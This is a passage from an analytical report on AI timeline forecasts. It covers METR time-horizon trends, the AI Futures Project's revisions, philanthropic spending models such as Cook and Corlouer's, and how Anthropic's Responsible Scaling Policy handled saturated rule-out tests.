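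That defence works as long as the gap between tidy and real work stays constant. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's graph with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a gap of that size would delay any forecast by about a year and a half, and a planner could simply add that delay. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and the METR figures in the comparison were reconstructed from a different index. If the slower growth continues, however, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecasts, because their doubling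 time will be wrong for real work.

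## Forecasts of advanced AI built on benchmark trends

To forecast advanced AI from a trend in time horizons, forecasters must decide how long a horizon would indicate advanced AI. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading AI company that automates its own programming and then, during 2027, builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

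The authors later added a note to *AI 2027* to clarify the year in its title. In April 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, and the scenario was closer to the 80th percentile for speed. Anyone planning a law or a budget around even odds should have started from a later date than 2027.

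### From task length to an automated coder

The project's later forecasts use the AI Futures Model, which it released in December 2025. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the METR time horizon that such a system would need. They then estimate the effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) needed to reach that horizon, and project when the leading company will have that much.

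The forecast then models a feedback loop in which automated coding speeds up AI research, which improves algorithms and raises effective compute sooner. The next stage automates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.

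Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, which can lead to "vastly different predictions".

A simplified calculation shows how different. Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Going from a horizon of h hours to H hours takes N = log₂(H/h) doublings, and the total wait is

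T = d × (r^N − 1) / (r − 1)

or simply d × N when r is 1. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 with a first doubling of four months, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Coder needs a one-year horizon | Coder needs a three-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 times as long as the last | June 2027 | July 2027 |
| 0.9 times | November 2027 | February 2028 |
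| The same time | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| 1.1 times | June 2029 | August 2030 |
| 1.2 times | October 2030 | December 2032 |
| 1.5 times | September 2038 | September 2050 |

With a three-year requirement, changing r from 0.9 to 1.5 moves the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The AI Futures Model measures difficulty in effective compute instead of calendar time and adds the feedback from automated research, so its dates differ from these, but the same problem applies to it. When r is below 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum has a limit. At 0.9 the limit is 40 months, so models would reach a horizon of any length, even a thousand years, by June 2029.

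Cotra notes that a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, whereas teams routinely break a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage while others did the pieces, and together they might complete projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

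After two doublings, the next one would take 3.2 months if r were 0.9 and 4.8 months if it were 1.1. The measurements aren't yet precise enough to show the difference. METR would have to date each doubling to within a few weeks, and its interval for Opus 4.6 alone was 3.6 doublings wide.

Forecasters therefore rely on judgment, and their dates change when their judgment changes. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a shorter doubling time and a cut in the required horizon from three years to one. In the table's constant-pace row, that cut alone brings the date forward by six months without any improvement in the models.

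### Forecasting from speed-ups instead

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

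Estimates of how much AI currently speeds up developers vary widely, although the required speedup is easier to specify than a required time horizon. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated a speedup of 4 times in an internal survey in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030 if the current speedup is 1.04 times and in September 2027 if it is 4 times.

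The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because the last model in the series was unusually strong, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The estimated growth rate is too high if employees exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, but it is unaffected if they always exaggerate by the same proportion.

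The project combines the time-horizon and uplift methods with a third, which extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors' August forecasts also show that they disagree about the automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
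| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are 40 years apart. A safety institute that wants to be ready for an unlikely but early arrival would get nearly the same deadline from all three, while a legislature deciding whether it can wait would get different answers depending on which forecaster it used.

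### How the forecasts have done so far

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also predicted too high a score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. OpenAI later found faulty problems in the benchmark, which imply that a model with no inside knowledge of the tests could score at most about 84%, less than either forecast. This limit doesn't fully explain AI 2027's error, because the best model in mid-2025 was still almost ten points below it.

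Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure comes from averaging the predictions within each category, then averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. With more data, the authors raised their 65% estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August. If progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027.

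The time-horizon prediction is the hardest to grade because the chart the project published in 2025 contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the chart. The forecast was therefore either nearly right or about 50% too fast, depending on which curve is used.

Other forecasters underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast how long the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a possible acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so more than half the doublings Cotra had predicted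 for the year had already occurred. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably.

By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. That guess may be too high. The best models reached about 40 hours on METR's new tasks in November, and if that figure doubles every 3.6 months, it would be around 50 at the end of the year.

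Forecasters have also changed their minds because of doubling times that METR later revised. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, he saw a doubling time of 135 days, which was faster than the historical 210 days but not a large jump. Five months later, METR used newer models and a new set of tasks to estimate that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

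Across a wider range of forecasts, underestimates have been more common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

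### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

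The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The project translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

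The authors then used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
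| Keeping only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives the earliest date. It simulates many possible futures, discards those without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and bases its forecast on the rest. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs come from the extreme end of its assumptions, where research automates quickly and keeps accelerating. Adding a requirement that the speed-up be only 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast slower. The result also depends on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, with the same 80% due to AI, the AI speed-up would be about 1.2, which would be much less surprising.

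The authors warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also warned that staff reports of uplift may be too optimistic, and they could not say with confidence why their model had failed. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking the evidence.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of METR's report but not the project's inferences from it. Evidence that AI is automating AI research does little to show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon master everything else, which may require data from fields outside AI. People who expect superintelligence to take decades usually doubt that step. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments, which costs money and can't keep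 growing as easily as software can improve.

Even some who share the project's alarm put the odds lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than a possibility. The other companies' reports differ too. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", with some components automated and humans still involved.

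### What the same models do at work

In 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing data on how well AI agents do the research tasks that their own staff give them. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this, without setting a success rate, as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

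OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports its main figure, that agents finish 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that in the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. METR's tasks allow none, so if OpenAI's later figures count assisted successes, the real gap is wider.

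Naam calculates that the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times the internal horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. These ratios rise to 111 and 114 if the path in the AI 2027 scenario replaces the METR extrapolation. Naam also estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those internal figures are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. For OpenAI, the ratio of 33 is fairer than 133 because it compares the company's data with the matching model instead of the estimated frontier.

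Critics have raised three objections to the comparison. One is that Naam estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, instead of using METR's own measurements. However, the gap doesn't depend on the index. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 in February, already six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months until October, it would reach five and a half hours, or 27 times OpenAI's figure.

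Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. It has published less data of this kind, so Naam could hardly include it. A lead at Anthropic would matter for predicting when the first company automates its research, but it can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than on benchmarks.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody could complete, but researchers may unknowingly delegate some, such as a request to reproduce a result that was wrong. If 10% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, fitting a curve like METR's to the rest, using 46% success at about three hours and 80% at 12 minutes, would raise the 80% horizon to about 30 minutes and cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 13. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length. The 50% horizon is much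 less sensitive to this problem, so it would be a better basis for comparison.

A test by Epoch AI suggests that the correction benchmark forecasts need varies from model to model, so a fixed factor may not work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable averaged 82% on these tasks and Astra 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

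OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress would probably be slower than progress on its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. It still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Scales without equal units

A claim that AI progress has doubled in speed also requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, which makes claims of acceleration hard to support. A model that scores 60% on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one that scores 40%, but nobody can say that it is 50% better.

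If each additional hour of time horizon represented an equal gain in capability, the step from Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at 12, would be a larger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. METR's graph instead treats each doubling as an equal gain, but that is also an assumption, and Nguyen and Fithian found in their re-analysis that it fails for short tasks.

The ECI gets its units from a formula. For a model of capability C and a benchmark of difficulty D, it assumes that

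score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch fits all the capabilities and difficulties together to match the known scores. On a benchmark with α equal to 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different spacing. The formula also applies the same shape to every benchmark, which is doubtful when some are full of faulty questions and others are not.

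People also design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the scale changes along with what it measures. Both the ECI and METR's time horizons show progress speeding up around 2024. Lewis points out that a shared flaw in how people build benchmarks could make progress appear to speed up in both, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

The argument matters for the November revision. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have gained about twice as much on the ECI since October 2025 as in earlier periods of the same length. METR's estimate overstates this acceleration if a point at the top of the index represents less improvement than a point lower down, and understates it if a point at the top represents more.

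Trends can be useful for forecasting even when their units are unequal. If the logarithm of the time horizon has risen in a straight line for years, a forecaster can extend the line without knowing what a doubling means, just as a doctor can predict a child's height from a growth chart without a theory of growth. The forecaster can then estimate when a given time horizon will be reached, but to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, they must also decide what time horizon it would have. Coding uplift avoids part of this difficulty, because an engineer who works twice as fast finishes in half the time regardless of benchmark scores.

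### Forecasts in government

The clearest link between these forecasts and a government is Kokotajlo's testimony to the US Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, which the AI Futures Project says he gave on 30 September 2026. The dates in the project's published forecasts at the time were outdated within six weeks.

The project wants its forecasts to affect policy. In August it published tentative proposals for regulating AI in the United States, and in its November update it called for pausing or substantially slowing frontier development, ideally followed by an international agreement. This advocacy gives officials a reason to examine the inputs, especially the required time horizon and the doubling times, before they adopt the dates, though it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

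No law, agency plan or public budget appears to take its dates from the AI Futures models, although some philanthropic funders plan their spending around timelines. Such influence would be fairly easy to detect because the project often revises its forecasts. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder became about two years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026, so a government that planned from it should also have moved its deadlines earlier. The Senate testimony shows only that legislators heard from a forecaster.

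## How philanthropic funders turn timelines into spending

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has made grants on AI risk since 2015, and it had its own staff forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Because it has also explained its planning in public for years, its records are a good place to check whether timelines have changed philanthropic budgets.

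### A forecast commissioned to choose causes

In 2019 Open Philanthropy began "worldview investigations" into debatable beliefs on which its choice of causes depended. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky gave the example of the belief that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. The team soon dropped its other questions to work only on whether such AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. Open Philanthropy wanted the answer to help it decide how to split its money between long-term risks and present-day causes such as global health, and which long-term risks to favour.

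Neither decision is about how much to spend on AI each year. Open Philanthropy built a model of spending over time for its present-day causes, and that model informed a decision to give $100 million to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* mentions no such model for AI.

The best-known product of the investigations was Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written while Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy. Its method, called biological anchors, uses estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to set the size of a comparable AI model, rather than extrapolating benchmark scores. Scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the data it needs, then give the computation required to train it, and the forecast date is when a developer could afford that much. The median forecast was about 2050, with roughly a 15%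 chance by 2036. Cotra asked readers not to circulate the charts widely, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

In August 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. The biggest reason was that Cotra now thought a lower bar, automating most machine-learning research, would be enough, since the resulting AI could speed up progress towards everything else. A smaller reason was that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted, most clearly on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on MMLU, which was saturated two years later.

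The forecast has kept changing. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, Cotra said that AI able to outperform the best human experts at any remote computer work would probably arrive in the early 2030s. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credited the report with foreseeing the AI boom but called its headline date, the 2050s, no longer plausible.

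Grants that changed with these dates are much harder to find. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants between 2015 and 2022 depended on simple judgments about people, such as whether someone was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. Cotra worked there for more than six years before making a grant, then made about 50 in some six weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving hundreds of people without money that its foundation had promised them. The forecast may well have helped keep AI among the funder's priorities, but it doesn't seem to have set the size or date of individual grants.

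### Spending now or later

A funder that saves earns a return and learns more about which projects work, but money left unspent when advanced AI arrives can no longer help prepare for it. After the report, Cotra began working on what the "last long-termist dollar" would buy, according to Cotra's *AMA*, an online question session in early 2021. By this standard, a project is worth funding today only if it does more good than the same money would do if it were spent last.

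Advocates of patient philanthropy had argued for investing now and giving more later, and some earlier estimates put the right spending rate at just over 1% of capital a year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, added AI timelines to the calculation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.) They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. With most of its features switched off, their model reduces to three equations:

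dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ p(t) × 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))) dt

Money M grows at the rate r and falls with spending x. Spending adds to a stock of research R, with diminishing returns because η is below 1. The last equation multiplies the probability p(t) that AGI arrives at time t by the chance of success with the research done by then, and sums the results over all dates. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with the first research, quickly in the middle, and slowly again at the end. R₀ is the midpoint of the curve, so a higher R₀ means a harder problem.

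The full model has about 40 adjustable inputs. It splits spending between research and influence over AI developers, and that influence can fade and become more expensive as others compete for it.

| Input | Central guess | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital for AI safety | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of that capital | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% within ten years | 5–40% at the start |
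| Effect of doubling research spending | Research grows 1.23 times as fast | 1.07–1.52 times |
| Effect of doubling influence spending | Influence grows 1.15 times as fast | 1.07–1.41 times |
| Yearly discount for other catastrophes | 2% | 0.5–5% |

A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest U. The next table gives the approximate share of capital to spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

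| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% a year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. Moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raises the best spending rate by about 40% if safety is easy and more than quadruples it if safety is hard. The S-shaped curve helps explain the difference. If safety is hard and timelines are long, a funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but a 2030 median leaves no time to save.

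Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These are relative gains, so 39% could mean a rise from 20% to 28%.

The model also allows for a "fire alarm", when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend quickly on last-minute work. An alarm that let the funder spend 20% of its money over the final year raised the measure of success by 56%. A benchmark could help provide such a warning, but only if it could still measure improvement in the relevant abilities.

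These results depend on the inputs, and Cook reports having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The estimate of available capital was soon wrong. It started from $32.3 billion held by donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Of that, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication. Halving the starting capital in the model cuts its measure of success by 31%, so an error in the capital estimate can matter as much as one in the timeline.

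The model also leaves out safety research that others fund, which its authors consider its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. And it assumes that spending can't delay AGI, though some funders pay for policy work meant to delay it.

### What a misread benchmark costs

A much simpler example with invented numbers shows how a test result could change a budget. A funder has $100 million. Advanced AI arrives in year 3 with probability p, and otherwise in year 15. The value of each year's spending before arrival is the logarithm of the amount spent, so each extra dollar in a year adds less than the one before. Spending after arrival has no value.

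If the funder spends a share s in the first three years, divided evenly, and the rest evenly over the next twelve, the expected value is

V = 3 ln(100s/3) + 12(1 − p) ln(100(1 − s)/12)

The second term carries the factor 1 − p because the later spending counts only if AI arrives late. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives 3/s = 12(1 − p)/(1 − s), and therefore

s = 3 / (3 + 12(1 − p))

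| Chance of arrival in year 3 | Share spent in years 1–3 | Yearly budget, years 1–3 | Yearly budget, years 4–15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 24% | $7.9 million | $6.3 million |
| 0.5 | 33% | $11.1 million | $5.6 million |
| 0.8 | 56% | $18.5 million | $3.7 million |

The early budget is always 1/(1 − p) times the later one. Investment returns would not change the shares, because when value is logarithmic they raise every plan's value by the same amount.

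Suppose the funder starts at p = 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) and then sees a startling benchmark score. It judges such a score four times as likely if AI is three years away as if it is fifteen years away. The odds become even, p rises to 0.5, and the funder moves $9.5 million into the first three years. But if the model scored well because of contamination, the score was about as likely either way and p should have stayed at 0.2. Saturation can cause the reverse mistake. A funder at 0.5 that mistakes flat scores on a saturated test for a slowdown, and gives them equal weight in the other direction, drops to 0.2 and takes $9.5 million out of the early years.

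The cost of each mistake is the share of the $100 million that the funder could lose and still do as well with the right plan. Planning on 0.5 when the evidence supports 0.2 costs about $2 million. Planning on 0.8 in the same situation costs about $19 million, and planning on 0.2 when the evidence supports 0.8 costs about $21 million. A funder that can't tell which of the three is right can plan on 0.5 and lose at most about $10 million. Small misreadings therefore cost little. These figures assume that the funder never discovers its mistake, so one that revises its plan every year would lose less.

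### Fast work and slow investments

The illustration assumes that all spending has its effect in the year the funder spends it. On that assumption, short timelines clearly favour early spending, because a dollar of research in the first three years counts whenever AI arrives, while a later dollar might come too late. Cook and Corlouer likewise found few cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should save for a later arrival. Starting early also has a practical advantage, because organisations need time to hire and expand and can't make up for a late start by spending twice as much.

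Training researchers takes years to produce results. If a training programme in the illustration produces nothing before year 4, funding it early is worthwhile only if AI arrives late. To match immediate research, it must achieve 1/(1 − p) times as much per dollar, where p is the probability that AI arrives early. That is 1.25 times as much at p = 0.2, twice as much at 0.5 and five times as much at 0.8. A programme three times as productive as immediate research is therefore worth funding at 0.5 but not at 0.8. If a funder raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 because it misread a benchmark, it can restore the money later, but the researchers it would have trained will start their careers years late.

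Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the general case for protecting some of this work. For example, building an AI safety community in China would probably take a long time, and China's attitude is more likely to matter if AI arrives late, whereas detailed plans for using existing safety techniques matter most if it arrives soon. Forethought accepts that many projects help in both cases, since research aimed at short timelines also builds a community that can later work on other problems. But it points out that funders can't put off all the slow work without losing something.

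Cotra gave 80,000 Hours a different reason to favour slow projects. If AI systems will soon do much of the fast intellectual work, people today can contribute most by starting projects that have to take a long time, such as building physical defences against pandemics or making the public familiar with the idea of a treaty between the United States and China. That argument holds even if timelines are fairly short, provided the projects finish before they are needed.

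### Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving does some of both. In 2025 it created a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. $1 billion is 25% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed for all AI safety funders, which matches their spending rate for a 2030 median and an easy problem. This comparison is rough because the available capital has changed since 2022.

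Coefficient Giving's first reason for urgency is shorter timelines. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, the revenue growth of AI companies and personal daily use of AI, but names no benchmark. The second reason is that other donors may soon bring a lot of new money, and organisations should be ready to use it. The funder adds that most of the work would be worth doing even on long timelines. It was also significantly increasing its spending on global health and farm animal welfare that year, so part of the growth may reflect a general decision to give faster.

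Shorter timelines did change how it looks for projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by one of its staff, explained that as timelines shortened, the AI teams shifted towards identifying gaps, recruiting founders and helping them start new organisations. To free staff for this, they closed a request for proposals, through which outside researchers could apply for grants. Applicants with slower projects lost a route to funding, though other routes remained.

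The same post suggests that staff time limits spending more than money does. It estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. The funder's reply did not discuss those five, but gave general reasons why a good organisation can still be short of money. For example, it may be waiting for a review, or it may be unable to use more money well enough to meet the funder's standard. If staff time is the limit, a shorter timeline can't raise spending much until the funder hires people or simplifies its approvals. Coefficient Giving has simplified its approvals somewhat. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator, and a $10 million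 grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

None of these statements connects a particular grant to a particular test result, and the timing doesn't settle whether one led to the other. Spending had already doubled in 2025, before METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. By spring 2026, months before the AI Futures Project's sharp November revision, a Coefficient Giving hiring notice described plans for around $1 billion across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks.

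Benchmarks may still have influenced the budget through the experts whose changing views the funder cites. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes its changed forecast partly to recent models beating expectations on benchmarks and in other evidence, including METR's time horizons. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, a safety research group. But benchmarks and other measures can give different pictures of progress. Cotra's review of predictions for 2025, in Planned Obsolescence, found that they were too high on almost every benchmark but far too low on AI companies' revenue, which was predicted to be about $17 billion a year and was actually $30.5 billion. A funder that watched only the benchmarks would have seen progress fall short of those predictions.

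There is clearer evidence of the reverse, that uncertainty about timelines led the funder to pay for tests. From late 2023, Cotra ran a programme that granted $25 million for benchmarks meant to show early whether AI agents were becoming capable of real work. Its guidance warned applicants that their tasks were probably too easy, even if they thought them hard enough.

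## Anthropic's safety policy and the tests that could no longer rule danger out

Some AI companies have written test results into their own rules for releasing models, so they had to make decisions early when the tests saturated. Anthropic was the first to adopt such rules, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. One of the policy's capability thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Anthropic at first checked new models against this threshold mainly with automated tests. By early 2026 its best model passed most of them, so the company relied on a survey of its staff instead. In November 2026 it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

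The first version of the policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic added the AI-research threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

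### Why a rule-out test needs failures

A rule-out test is a test that a model must fail before its developer can conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The test is easier than the dangerous work, so failing it is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model has it.

A hypothetical example shows how such a test becomes less useful. Suppose that before testing, a new model has a 10% chance of having the ability, and that a model with the ability passes the test 95% of the time. The usefulness of the result then depends on how often models without the ability pass.

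| Models without the ability pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the time | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| 50% of the time | 1.1% | 17.4% |
| 90% of the time | 5.3% | 10.5% |

In the last row, nearly every model passes, and a pass raises the estimate from 10% to 10.5%. Failures are rare, and they are also less reassuring than they used to be.

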